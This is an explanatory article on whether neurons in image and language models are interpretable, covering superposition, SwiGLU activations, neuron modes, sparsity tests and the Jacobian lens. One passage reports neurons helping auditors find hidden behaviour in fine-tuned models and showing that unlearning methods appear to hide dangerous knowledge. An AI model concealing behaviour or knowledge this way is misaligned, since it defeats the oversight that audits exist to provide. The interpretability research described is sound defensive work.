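InceptionV1's last layers were still hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to its architecture. Engineers later changed the design of image networks to help deep layers learn, and this also made the neurons easier to interpret. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but in an improved version with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were interpretable. He trained versions that differed in size by up to 300 times and reports that all of them were broadly interpretable. The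 smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

According to 高, he also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, by reducing one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If superposition were the network's response to a shortage of neurons, each of the ten should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, one responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where superposition did appear, the features were independent, so no pair was more natural to merge than any other. Curves at neighbouring angles are related, which may be why the network merged them.

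### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends its response to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic.

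Under superposition, knowing one thing a neuron responds to reveals almost nothing about the others. Recursive generalisation predicts that a chain of related steps connects a neuron's responses. But people can link almost any two things given enough steps, so a plausible chain constructed afterwards is weak evidence. Watching a neuron acquire its responses during training is a better test. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and reports that their responses spread into neighbouring concepts.

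### Gates and poles

Neurons in most current language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in earlier examples. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of weights for reading the residual stream x, called the gate weights g and the input weights u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^−t)

The neuron then adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector of output weights. SiLU leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate.

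If g · x is 4 and u · x is 3, the activation is 11.8. If u · x is −3 instead, the activation is −11.8, and the neuron adds a multiple of −w. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.2 when u · x is 3. A SwiGLU neuron can therefore have both large positive and large negative activations, and researchers often interpret the two separately.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

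Counting poles rather than neurons makes the new figure look better, because a neuron with unrelated positive and negative poles can count as two clean units. The figure also depends on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron activates most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise.

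### Grouping a neuron's uses into modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so they concentrated on the strong activations.

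They then traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones it affected. Activations with similar connections form a mode, even if they occur in very different texts. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

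- Detection: another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions replaced the real values. They repaired 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
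- Writing: using the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The simulation and writing tests are more demanding than the correlation scores of 2023, because a vague description would not be enough to predict activations or beat the strongest natural examples. The detection test is easier. Even a description that is much too broad can score well, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron.

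Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. This matters because Heap and colleagues had found readable SAE latents in networks with random weights. If random combinations of neurons had equally few modes, the result would be weak evidence about neurons in particular. The main figures cover only neurons, so they do not show how much neurons differ from random directions.

Results may also depend on the texts used for testing. On the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Developers need interpretability most when a model behaves unexpectedly, and descriptions that work on familiar text might fail then.

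### How many neurons one token needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. The table covers the dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
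|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The number needed matters more to someone who wants to explain a prediction, and 286,000 neurons are still far too many to examine, even if each one is interpretable.

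The figure of 92.2 per cent also excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues did not switch off any of the shared expert's neurons. If these are counted, their method keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

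In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons respond to few distinct tokens largely because the router has already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is not known whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested.

A single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues had needed about as many latents and error terms for the same task, but far more neurons. Transluce also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, a step that Anthropic had traced with transcoder latents in its attribution graphs.

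### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in a research programme at Anthropic, reconsidered three reasons researchers had given up on reading neurons directly. One neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the same concept can look different in different layers, and a fact seems to be spread over many neurons. They argue that these problems look less serious if one examines what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire.

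A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so interpreting the neuron requires finding out how w affects the rest of the model. One way to do this is with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how small changes to one set of numbers affect another. The J-lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one matrix per layer. Applying this matrix to w shows which words the neuron makes the model more likely to produce.

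One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description is based on the texts that activate it and does not mention John. Those texts make the neuron look polysemantic, even though it adds the same name in both cases.

Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is good evidence that a typical neuron's output is not an arbitrary mixture. But it does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one kind of input, since the "John" neuron responds to more than one and still passes this test.

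The finding also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy slopes, which distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original lens may have missed some concepts that neurons contribute.

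To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This seems to conflict with the crosscoder result that a latent's atoms change direction from layer to layer. Both can be true if the model gradually changes the direction it uses for a concept while later layers still respond to the old one.

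On the third objection, they agree that facts are distributed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. Editing the fact remains difficult because several routes lead to the same answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful, selecting them by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. They also helped show that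 most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. SAEs have also tended to do worse than trained classifiers at detection, and unlike neurons, they require training a dictionary first.

### Which findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use. A unit might fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, play one causal role or resist division into smaller parts. It can meet one criterion and fail another. When Bricken and colleagues found that a person could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, they were judging mainly what made it fire. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron's role in circuits, and Shone and Dunlap judge what it contributes.

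The older comparison also used a very small transformer, so it does not contradict results from large modern models. The new results do not show that neurons are now as readable as latents. Going from 1.7 per cent to about 90 per cent required better models and much better tools, and the same tools would probably also improve descriptions of latents. A fair test would have the same agents describe neurons and transcoder latents from one model.

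Evidence from older image networks is harder to use against Cammarata, because he agrees that their architecture was a problem. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, a 2012 network, more completely and understandably than its neurons did. That could well be true of AlexNet but not of newer designs.

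Findings conflict more directly on what SAEs do. According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the SAE creates some of the confusion it is supposed to remove. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found the opposite in that network's early layers, where SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors missing among the individual neurons. Reading neurons one at a time can miss features like these, which no single neuron represents.

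Several researchers think the essay claims too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch (newsroomamerica.com, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

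Bricken and colleagues had already argued that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons. If two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension.

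Even if neurons were readable, the residual stream could still hold concepts in superposition. It has no neurons of its own and only a few thousand dimensions in a large model, but hundreds of thousands of neurons or more write to it. Their output vectors have to overlap, even if each neuron contributes one clear concept. Attention also reads from the residual stream, so explaining why a model attends to a particular word still requires separating directions there, with an SAE or some other method.
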